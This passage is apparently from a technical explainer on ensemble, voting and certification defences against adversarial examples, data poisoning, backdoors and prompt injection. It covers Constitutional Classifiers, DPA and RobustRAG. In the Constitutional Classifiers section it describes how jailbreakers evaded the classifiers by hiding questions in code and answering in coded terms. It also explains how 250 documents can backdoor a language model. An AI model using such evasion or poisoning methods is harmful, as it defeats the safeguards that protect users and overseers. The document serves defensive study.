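The third combines three detectors of adversarial examples that different researchers had designed separately. It rejects an image if any one of them objects.

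He and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of each system. The attacker searched for a small change that worked on all the members at once, by minimising:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · [J₁(x′) + J₂(x′) + …]

The first term keeps the altered image x′ close to the original x. Each J is a penalty that shrinks as one member's output gets closer to the wrong answer, and c sets the balance between closeness and these penalties. For the specialists, the sum covered every network that had to agree on the attacker's chosen digit. For feature squeezing, the search followed the gradients for the original and smoothed images and checked the colour-reduced copy separately, because reducing the colours destroys the gradient.

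The attacks got past all three combinations. The table shows the average size (ℓ2 norm) of the change to each image, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Defence and images | No defence | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, MNIST digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1, MNIST digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors, CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

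The combinations forced the attacker to make larger changes, but most of the increase could come from one part. On MNIST, colour reduction alone required a change of 3.86, and adding smoothing raised this by only 23%. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues found smaller changes against the whole of feature squeezing (0.601) than against colour reduction alone (0.945). An image that passes the combined test will almost always fool the colour-reduced classifier too, so the search against colour reduction had probably missed easier attacks. The changes also stayed small. A change of length 0.18, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by less than one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

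The detectors shared weaknesses even though their designers had worked independently. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. One detector missed more than 90% of the images made against either of the other two, so it added almost nothing to the vote.

### Training the members to differ

If shared weaknesses defeat a vote, developers can try to train them away. Adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which Pang and colleagues published in 2019, adds two rewards to the usual training loss:

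L₁ + … + L_k − α · H − β · Vol²

L₁ to L_k are the members' ordinary losses, and α and β set the strength of the rewards. H measures how widely the ensemble's combined prediction spreads over the classes. To compute Vol, ADP takes each member's probabilities for the wrong answers, scales them to a vector of length 1, and measures the volume that the vectors span. For two members, Vol² is 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between the vectors. If both members rank "dog" as the most likely mistake for a picture of a cat, the angle is small and the reward is near 0. If one ranks "dog" and the other "truck", the reward is near 1. Pang and colleagues hoped that an attack pushing one member towards "dog" would then not push the other the same way.

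In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) doubted ADP's reported accuracy of 48.4% against small input changes. The original tests had used only ten steps of PGD and two closely related attacks, probably too few to find the most damaging changes. When larger changes were allowed, the ensemble also appeared more robust than a leading adversarially trained model (30.4% against 27.8%), which was unlikely for a method that never trains on attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report defeating all 13 defences they examined, including ADP.

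Another of the 13 borrowed from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a damaged message. Each class gets a string of zeros and ones, and each network learns to predict one position in the string. The ensemble chooses the class whose string is closest to the predictions. If every pair of strings differs in at least five positions, the ensemble can still choose the right class when two networks are wrong. Its developers reported 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255.

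Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the defence kept nearly 40% accuracy even when the attacker could change every pixel value by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so no classifier's true accuracy can exceed the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The high figure pointed to gradient masking, which came from an unstable series of calculations at the end of the networks. When they removed those calculations and used a better attack, accuracy fell below 5%.

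Diversity also gives limited protection against a white-box attacker. Suppose each of k networks has a score that falls fastest along its own direction, and these directions are all at right angles. A change along one direction leaves the other networks unaffected, so attacks don't transfer. But the attacker can move along the sum of the directions and lower every score at once. For a change of the same size, each score falls 1/√k as much as it would if the attacker targeted that network alone, so fooling all k networks takes √k times the distortion. With three networks, fooling all of them takes 1.73 times the distortion, and fooling a majority of two takes 1.41 times.

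He and colleagues attacked a set of specialist networks, eleven of which had to agree on the attacker's digit. If the directions that fooled each network had been at right angles to one another, the attack would have required roughly 3.3 times the usual distortion. The measured factor was 1.8, which suggests that the networks' weaknesses overlapped a good deal.

Later methods aim more directly to stop images that fool one member from fooling the others. *DVERGE* (2020) constructs images that exploit one member's weakness and trains the other members to classify them correctly. *TRS* (2021) penalises members whose gradients point in similar directions. It also makes each network's output change more smoothly, because gradients that differ at one image may align at a nearby one. Both methods can hinder an attacker who has only a substitute model, but an attacker with full access to the ensemble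 can still compute a combined direction in which to change the image.

Some developers make the models in an ensemble differ by changing their inputs. Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, combined up to 72 classifiers, each trained on images that had been rotated, shifted, compressed or otherwise transformed. The error rate usually fell as they added classifiers, but their white-box test used a single-step attack, which is much weaker than PGD. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) ran adaptive attacks on this type of ensemble and concluded that it "cannot provide expected robustness". A review in *CARE* (2024) found the wider evidence on ensembles in security applications too mixed to settle whether they help.

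### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found their voters inside a single network. They had noticed that an attack that makes a network classify a dog as a car leaves the predictions from its earlier layers mostly at "dog". They therefore let several layers vote. The network also received each image at four resolutions at once, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. To keep one layer from dominating, they combined the scores with a rule called CrossMax:

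1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores, so that its favourite class gets 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Take the median or, say, the third-highest remaining score for each class, and choose the class with the largest.

Without adversarial training, the network kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. These results would have put it close to the best adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and ahead of them on CIFAR-100.

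Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, retrained it with the published code and measured 61.8% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They then improved the attack one step at a time:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Attack a copy that replaces CrossMax with a plain average, then transfer the images | 32.6% |
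| Also average the gradient over many random runs | 27.5% |
| Also use more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

The best combination of attacks, which used only existing techniques, reduced the defence's accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. CrossMax and the random changes had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

The first version of this critique was wrong because a bug allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected the figures and now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program. Their final results come from only 100 images, and they couldn't test the larger models in the original paper because nobody had released them. But the fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be due to the small sample.

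### Adversarial training for a whole ensemble

Ensembles resist attacks better when adversarial training treats all the members as one model. Grefenstette and colleagues generated attacks against the average output of two networks and trained both networks on them. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 500-step PGD attack.

| Model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 4% |
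| Two ordinary networks, averaged | 2% |
| One adversarially trained network | 44% |
| One adversarially trained network of about twice the size | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained separately and then averaged | 47% |
| Two networks, adversarially trained together | 52% |

Training the two networks together gained five points over training them separately. Training against attacks on the ensemble seems to make the networks compensate for each other's errors. In a jointly trained ensemble of four, the members had robust accuracies between 24% and 44% individually and about 50% together.

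A weak test can make an ensemble look more robust than it is. The pair of ordinary networks kept 52% accuracy after 5 steps of PGD and 38% after 20, but only 2% after 500. Averaging made adversarial inputs slower to find but did not remove them.

Ensemble adversarial training, despite its name, usually protects a single model. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) describes it as augmenting the training data with perturbations transferred from other models. Tramèr and colleagues introduced the method in 2018 because a model trained on its own single-step attacks can learn to make those attacks weaker. It has no such influence over attacks made on separate, fixed models. The method gave strong protection against black-box attacks. The other models are needed only during training, so the finished system takes no more computation to run than an ordinary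 one, but it also has no other models to check its outputs during use.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs only one model. The software adds random noise to every pixel of an image and classifies the result. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and returns the most common answer. Developers usually train the model on noisy images too, so that it can still recognise them.

This vote comes with a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the result:

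R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. With a σ of 0.5 and a 90% vote, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. However the model behaves, a change of length d leaves the winning class with at least this share:

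Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.3 can reduce the 90% vote to 75% at worst. At 0.64 the bound reaches 50%, and the guarantee ends. The certificate guarantees only that smaller changes cannot alter the answer, not that the original answer was correct.

The independence assumption that fails for separate models holds here by design, because the defender draws fresh noise for every copy and the attacker has to choose an image before knowing the draws. The remaining uncertainty comes from estimating p with a finite sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least about 87%, which reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.56.

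Each prediction may take 1,000 passes through the model, and the heavy noise lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The certificate also covers only a narrow range of attacks. A radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image covers changes of about 3 steps in every pixel value, below the usual limit of 8. Covering all changes of up to 8 steps would take a radius of 1.74, and at the same noise level one class would need about 99.97% of the votes. The changes made by adding a visible sticker or cropping a phishing page are far larger than either radius.

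For text, Chai and colleagues replace noise with rewording. A language model writes several versions of a post with the same meaning, several detectors score each version, and a weighted average of the scores decides whether the post is harmful. Rewording a disguised hateful post should remove the disguise while preserving the hateful meaning. This gives a guarantee only as far as the rewriting is faithful and the detectors classify the new versions correctly. The rewriting model also reads the attacker's text, so an instruction planted in the post could interfere with the rewriting.

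### Cameras with lidar

Parts that work on different physical principles should share fewer weaknesses. Many self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A picture of a pedestrian on the back of a van may fool the camera, but the lidar measures a flat surface. Fog, glare and darkness also affect the two sensors differently.

The sensors can check each other only on what both can measure. Lidar can confirm that an object stands by the road but generally can't read the number on a speed sign, so it has no useful vote when stickers make the camera misread 35 as 85.

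An attacker can also fool both the camera and the LiDAR with a single change. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, optimised the shape of ordinary-looking objects such as traffic cones so that neither sensor's software would detect them. This was possible because shape determines both where the laser pulses bounce and how the object looks in a photograph. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several kinds of objects and fusion methods. In simulation, a car running an industry-grade driving system hit the object every time. They tested printed objects with real sensors, but only simulated the collisions.

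### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic applies the same idea to jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, placed two classifiers around Claude, one to check the user's input and one to check the output as the model writes it. Either can block the exchange, so an attack has to get past both and past Claude's own training. The researchers trained the classifiers on synthetic examples that a language model generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

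On test requests about nuclear, chemical and biological topics, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against Claude alone, 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both the input and output classifiers. The output classifier stopped about three quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed. On a separate set of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, an improved version of the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It led to about 19 more refusals in 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38 percentage points) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

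Anthropic also offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method for extracting detailed answers to all ten test questions. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total trying, and none succeeded. They were testing an early prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't show that the improved version, with its low refusal rate, is equally resistant.

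Further testing showed that the two classifiers could miss an exchange that was recognisably harmful only as a whole, because each checked only half of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a forbidden question through harmless-looking computer code, so that the input classifier missed it. They then told Claude to answer in a private code, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output classifier missed the answer.

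Anthropic first replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that scores the output together with the input. It then added a lightweight first stage so that the more compute-intensive classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges. In the production version, this first stage is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations that Claude computes anyway and so adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

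On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe paired with a classifier let fewer attacks through than two classifiers did. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers. All of them were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably came from their inputs, which were Claude's internal activations for the probe and the text for the classifiers.

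The table compares the designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100% | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
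| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 queries | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 queries | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 queries | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is large and easy to verify. Refusals fell by less than Cunningham and colleagues suggest when they compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Their own measurement of the older design gives 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less often than the final one.

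The evidence that the newest design is more robust is weak. If it and the oldest design were equally vulnerable per query, a result at least this favourable to the newest would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours with the production system. The two-stage design had also withstood the bounty programme, but outside experts later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

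## Voting across separate data and components to contain poisoning

An ensemble can also protect against poisoned training data if the developer controls which data each member learns from. Suppose the bank divides its past payments among 250 fraud classifiers, so that each payment helps to train only one of them. A poisoned payment can corrupt only that classifier, and the other 249 can outvote it. The developer can calculate how many classifiers a given number of poisoned payments could have affected, so he doesn't have to rely on the members having different weaknesses.

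### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a certificate. Their method, DPA, uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each training example into a number. With k classifiers, it works as follows:

1. Compute the hash of each example and divide it by k. The remainder decides which of k partitions the example joins. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
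2. Train one classifier on each partition, with the examples in a fixed order and a fixed random seed, so that the same data always produce the same classifier.
3. Give a new input to all k classifiers and choose the most common answer. If two classes tie, choose the one with the lower number.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the bank instead assigned payments to partitions in turn, one extra payment at the start would move every later payment to a different partition and could change all the classifiers.

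Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c, and n_c′ the number for another class c′. The theorem guarantees that the answer stays the same as long as the attacker has inserted and deleted no more than ρ examples in total:

ρ = ⌊ (n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of [n_c′ + 1(c′ < c)]) / 2 ⌋

The term 1(c′ < c) equals 1 if the tie rule favours c′, and 0 otherwise. The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.

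Each inserted or deleted example belongs to one partition, so it can change only one classifier's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. To change the result, an attacker must therefore insert or delete at least half as many examples as there are votes in the lead.

Suppose 180 of 250 classifiers vote for "fraud", 50 for "legitimate" and 20 for "needs more data". The lead is 130, so the answer withstands 65 insertions or deletions, which at worst leave a tie at 115 votes each, or 64 if the tie rule favours the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different partition, so the answer withstands only 32 altered examples.

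The theorem holds regardless of what the poison contains or how much the attacker knows. The developer doesn't need a clean dataset to apply it, only the votes of the existing classifiers. If their training data differs from the clean version by at most ρ changes, training on the clean version would have given the same answer.

This guarantee extends to backdoors. For an input that contains the trigger, the ensemble gives the same answer as it would have after clean training. That answer can still be wrong, for example if a sticker on a road sign would have made the clean ensemble misclassify the sign. The lead may also be smaller on images with the sticker than on the ordinary test images for which researchers report certificates.

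### How much poison the certificates cover

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table shows how many insertions or deletions the ensemble provably withstood on at least half of the test images, counting only images it classified correctly.

| Dataset | Classifiers, k | Changes withstood | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one classifier |
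|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% | 76.97% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% | 35.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% | 23.20% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% | 35.64% |

The lead can't exceed k, so no certificate can exceed k/2. A larger k raises this ceiling but gives each classifier less training data. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each trains on about 50 images, and the ensemble gets fewer than half of the test images right even without an attack. Handwritten digits are so easy to tell apart that 3,000 classifiers trained on about 20 images each still produce a good majority.

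The best k depends on the attack the developer expects. On CIFAR-10, 50 classifiers protect slightly more images than 250 against 10 changes, but against 20 changes, 50 classifiers protect 19% of the images and 250 protect 34%.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisoned examples for every test image. A real attacker has to poison the dataset once, and the examples that make the model mistake a cat for a dog may not change its prediction for a truck. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, therefore compute the largest number of predictions that one poisoned dataset can change. This suits a developer who worries about overall accuracy, but a bank that fears one very large theft needs the guarantee for the individual payment.

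Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only the labels. Levine and Feizi's second method trains every classifier on all the images without their labels and divides only the labels among the partitions. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers trained this way reached 89.02% clean accuracy, and their predictions for at least half of the test images withstood 392 false training labels. The bank could use this method against customers who falsely dispute payments, but not against the gang that adds its own payments.

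That gang could easily exceed a limit of 65 insertions, since it sends hundreds of payments to its shell company. The bank can make this harder by hashing the payee's account number instead of the whole payment, so that all payments to one payee fall into the same partition. By the same proof, the limit is then 65 corrupt payees rather than 65 corrupt payments. To exceed it, the gang would have to open 66 companies, each with a convincing history.

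### Bagging and Finite Aggregation

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an older way to build an ensemble. Each model trains on its own random sample of the data, so the same example can appear in several samples. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that bagging's prediction also stays the same if the number of changed training examples is below a threshold. On MNIST, the paper certified 91.1% of the test images against 100 modified, deleted or inserted training examples.

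Poisoning reaches far fewer models when each model trains on a small sample. Developers who use bagging to improve accuracy may give each model half of the data, so a single poisoned example reaches about half of the voters. If 200 of 60,000 labels are false and each model learns from 50 labels, Levine and Feizi calculate that random sampling exposes 15.4% of the models. Separate partitions expose at most 16.7%. Random sampling does slightly better here because several false labels can fall into the same sample. However, the developer can only estimate the vote shares from the models he trains, so his certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

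In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report that DPA certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 images against 10 poisoned examples, while methods based on random samples certified less than 40%. The ranking can change when the attacker alters existing examples. On MNIST, DPA with 1,200 classifiers certifies 92.11% of images against 100 insertions, slightly more than Jia and colleagues' 91.1%. But 100 alterations count as 200 changes for DPA, and it certifies only 86.45% of images against that many.

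Finite Aggregation, the new method in that paper, uses each example to train several classifiers. It divides the data into k × d small partitions, copies each partition into d different training sets, and trains k × d classifiers. Each classifier is still trained on about 1/k of the data, and each example is still used to train 1/k of them.

The improvement comes from counting more carefully how many votes each poisoned example can change. Suppose k is 50 and d is 16, so there are 800 classifiers and a poisoned example reaches 16 of them. If all 16 had voted for the right class, the poison could switch them to the runner-up and reduce the lead by 32 votes. If 12 had voted for the right class and 4 for the runner-up, it could switch only the 12, reducing the lead by 24. DPA's theorem has to assume the maximum loss for every poisoned example.

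On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, Finite Aggregation raised the share of images certified against 10 changes from 46.44% to 50.31%, at about the same clean accuracy. This required roughly 32 times as much training, because it used 1,600 classifiers instead of 50.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how far any defence could improve on these small gains. If even the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to classify an input correctly, then no defence that learns from N possibly poisoned examples can withstand more than N/n poisoned ones, to within a constant factor such as two or ten.

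Intuitively, if a task takes n examples to learn and the attacker has poisoned one example in every n, any group large enough to learn from will typically contain some poison. With 50,000 training images and a task that needs 1,000 of them, the most a defence could tolerate would be on the order of 50 poisoned images.

The three researchers proved the relation for some simplified problems. In one, the learner knows which inputs belong together and only needs to match k groups to k labels. The learner needs a number of examples proportional to k, and an attacker can defeat any reasonable method by poisoning a share of the data proportional to 1/k. They also proved the relation for a task that requires pure memorisation and for classes that form round clouds of points. For real images and text, the relation remains a conjecture.

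If the conjecture is true, DPA is already close to the best possible defence. A developer can divide N training examples among N/n classifiers, with n examples each, and the winning class's lead in votes will grow in proportion to N/n. Improving the defence therefore means finding classifiers that learn from fewer examples. One method is automatic data augmentation, which shows a classifier many altered versions of each image. In tests on CIFAR-10, classifiers trained this way needed only about half as many images for the same accuracy, so the ensemble could have twice as many members and withstand about twice as much poison. On traffic signs, the amount of poison it could withstand more than tripled.

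Levine and Feizi tested an easy task, telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST. They grouped the images into two clusters without using labels, then used the labels only to decide which cluster was which. A single correct label is almost enough for that. The method classified 95.5% of test images correctly, and provably kept doing so with up to 5,952 false labels out of 13,007.

The conjecture assumes that every example is equally suspect. A developer who knows that part of the data is sound, for example that the images are sound even if the labels might not be, may do much better than the conjectured limit.

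### Costs and benefits on a larger dataset

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. In an ensemble of k classifiers, they divided the width of each classifier's layers by √k to save computation. Since the computation per image grows roughly with the square of the width, k narrow networks should together need about as much computation as one full-width network.

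They also planted backdoors by adding a black patch to some training images and labelling them all as one class. The last two columns of the table show how often the patch then worked on test images. The large patch covered 16 by 16 pixels and appeared in 32 training images, while the small one covered a single pixel and appeared in 3,843.

| Classifiers | Clean accuracy | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Large patch succeeds | Small patch succeeds |
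|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.53% | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds | 70.27% | 80.89% |
| 3 | 35.92% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds | 54.20% | 75.04% |
| 7 | 25.96% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds | 47.36% | 29.08% |
| 16 | 18.29% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds | 22.51% | 2.13% |

Training took less computation, and the slower classification would be acceptable for many uses, but the loss of accuracy would not. Even with three classifiers, accuracy fell by almost 17 percentage points. The loss was smaller when the right class only had to be among 100 guesses, with 16 classifiers scoring 83.17% and the single network 97.03%. A developer can estimate the loss in advance by training one classifier on 1/k of the data, because the vote usually adds only a few points when the individual classifiers are accurate.

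The last two columns show far more protection than the certificate guarantees. Sixteen classifiers can be certified against at most eight insertions or deletions, yet they greatly weakened an attack with 3,843 poisoned images. The certificate assumes that one bad example is enough to corrupt a classifier, but these attacks needed many.

Wang and Feizi attribute the extra protection to what they call poisoning overfitting. If the training set shrinks and the share of poison stays the same, the classifier sees fewer poisoned examples and may memorise them without learning a general rule that the patch decides the class. This protection depends on the attack. With 384 examples of the large patch, each of the 16 classifiers saw about 24, and the backdoor still worked 97.25% of the time, almost as often as against a single network.

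### 250 documents against an ensemble of language models

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents can backdoor a language model, which is a severe test for this defence. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but 250 documents were enough to backdoor all of them. In smaller fine-tuning tests, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data.

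By Levine and Feizi's theorem, a certificate against 250 inserted documents requires the winning answer to lead the runner-up by about 500 votes. Even if every model agreed, the developer would need at least 500 separately trained models, or 501 if the tie rule favours the runner-up. If 70% of the models chose the winning answer and 20% the runner-up, the developer would need 1,000. These figures are calculated from the theorem rather than measured in an experiment.

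The main obstacle to training many language models on separate data is the quality of the resulting models, more than the cost of training them. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and used 260 billion tokens. Divided among 500 models, that leaves 520 million tokens each. By their rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which would be far too weak for most uses of language models. Developers of leading models train on as much good text as they can get because it makes the models better, so the amount of data they need (n in the Lethal Dose Conjecture) is close to the amount they have (N).

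DPA is also harder to apply to text generation, because it certifies one choice from a fixed list and a language model makes a choice at every token. Each choice would need its own lead in the vote, and models that agree on the meaning may still split their votes between "large" and "big".

A much smaller ensemble might still stop this particular attack. If a developer divided the training text at random among three models, each would train on about 83 of the 250 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues saw no successful backdoor with 100. Dividing the data helps only if, as they found, the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data.

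This protection is also calculated, and it is modest. An attacker who knew about the three models could publish 750 documents, so that each model read about 250. An attacker who could also predict the hash could win the vote by aiming 500 documents at two of the models. Wang and Feizi make this harder by multiplying each part of an example by a random weight before adding the parts up, which helps as long as the weights remain secret. Souly and colleagues also tested only a few document counts, so a different backdoor might need far fewer than 100.

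### Isolating retrieved documents

Dividing the material works better for documents that a language model looks up while answering, because the model itself is not divided. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Normally the model reads all the passages together, so an instruction in one of them can make it ignore the rest. The paper's system, RobustRAG, divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

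With six passages in three groups of two, one malicious passage can spoil only one of the three answers. The combination is harder than in a classifier because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions:

- In the keyword method, software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each word at most once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without seeing the passages again.
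- In the decoding method, the model computes the probabilities of the next token separately for each group, and the software combines them before choosing a token. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so one bad group can take at most 1 from the total for the right token and add at most 1 to the total for a wrong one.

The decoding method limits damage in the same way as DPA, where one poisoned example can reduce a lead by at most two votes.

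On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues proved that the answer would remain correct whatever a malicious passage contained. Their tests mostly assumed one such passage among ten. RobustRAG reduced the success rate of actual attacks, including prompt injection, from over 90% to about 10%. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, all much weaker than current ones. Newer models would change the percentages but should matter little for the argument behind the proof.

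The certificate requires that useful passages outnumber malicious ones. Popular questions usually meet this condition, since an attacker would struggle to control most of a good search engine's top results. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier is a harder case. When an employee asks for a supplier's bank details, only one genuine email may contain the account number, so an attacker who sends three emails with a different number has the majority. RobustRAG would stop the attacker's instruction to ignore all other sources from affecting the other groups, but his account number would still get the most votes.

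Isolation also prevents the model from combining facts across groups. If one email names the supplier's new bank and another gives the account number, the two may be placed in different groups, so that no group has the full answer. Larger groups reduce this problem, but each malicious passage then spoils more of the material. The system must also run the model once per group, which increases the computation needed for each answer.

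### Combining models from several suppliers

A buyer who suspects the suppliers more than the data can take a model from each of three companies and use the majority answer. If one company has planted a backdoor, the trigger should not affect the other two models, which outvote the bad one as long as both answer correctly. Voting is more promising here than against adversarial examples, which often fool several models at once.

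The companies may still share a source of poison. Several of them collect training text from the public web, so the same few hundred documents could enter all their datasets. Souly and colleagues found that one set of documents worked on models of very different sizes, which makes this more worrying. The companies may also have fine-tuned the same open model, so a backdoor in that model could appear in all three products.

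Merging combines models by averaging their weights, so the buyer only has to run one. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes this as a way to clean a suspect text classifier. The buyer downloads several other models for the same task from public collections and takes the plain average of all the models' weights. This should weaken a backdoor present in only one of them. The other models may be compromised too, provided that they contain different backdoors.

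If a backdoor changes one model's weights by Δ, averaging n models reduces that change to Δ/n. With six models, a sixth of the change remains, which may be too little for the trigger to work. But an attacker who expects the merger can make the change six times as large, so that the average contains the whole backdoor. Unlike a majority vote, which limits each model to one vote, a plain average sets no limit on how far one model can move the result. The enlarged change might make the attacker's model behave oddly on its own, so testing each model before merging would help.

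No certificate like DPA's is available for merged weights. Levine and Feizi point out that a deep network's answers depend on its weights in a highly non-linear way, so the effect of a small remaining change can't be predicted. *BadMerging* (2024) presents backdoor attacks on model merging, and *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) proposes a countermeasure.

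Merging also requires models of the same design, and averaging usually works well only if they were fine-tuned from the same base model. Any backdoor in the base model is then in every model being merged, so averaging does not weaken it. According to *Backdoor Vectors* (2025), pre-trained models can also have inherent triggers, which are natural weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. Models fine-tuned from the same base are likely to share these too.

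### Parts that every voter shares

All these methods assume that the compromised parts stay in the minority, but in DPA even a minority can change the result. If the top two classes receive 180 and 50 votes from 250 classifiers, an attacker needs to corrupt only 66 classifiers, or 26%. The number needed is about half the lead, which is smallest on difficult inputs.

The count is also valid only if the voters are separate, and a small oversight can break this condition. Levine and Feizi based their MNIST classifiers on published code that rescaled every image using averages from the whole training set, even though each classifier was supposed to learn from only a small part of it. One poisoned image could therefore have slightly affected every classifier, and the theorem would not have applied. They corrected the code to compute the averages separately for each partition.

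The classifiers in their method for false labels share much more, because they all extract features with one network trained on all the images. This is safe under the method's threat model, in which the attacker can't alter the images. An attacker who can alter them may corrupt the shared network and with it every vote, however large the winning margin. A bank that fine-tunes 500 classifiers from one purchased model takes the same risk with its supplier. RobustRAG likewise uses one language model for every group of passages, so it protects against bad documents but not against a backdoor in the model.

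The software that counts the votes is also a shared component. An intruder who edits it can make it report any answer without touching the models. Adding more models does not prevent this. The bank has to restrict who can change the counting code and check that the version in use is the one it approved.

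## How behaviour is compared with an approved baseline

The bank needs a record of what it approved so it can check that the approved version is the one in use. It also needs this record to interpret test results, because a score of 94% is a drop if last month's score was 98%.

### What the approved baseline contains

A single figure such as "98.8% accuracy" is a poor baseline. If an intruder makes the fraud classifier pass ten more fraudulent payments and hold ten fewer legitimate ones, its accuracy stays the same. The bank should therefore store the approved model's output for every test input, along with whatever it needs to run that model again.

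| Record | Fraud classifier | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
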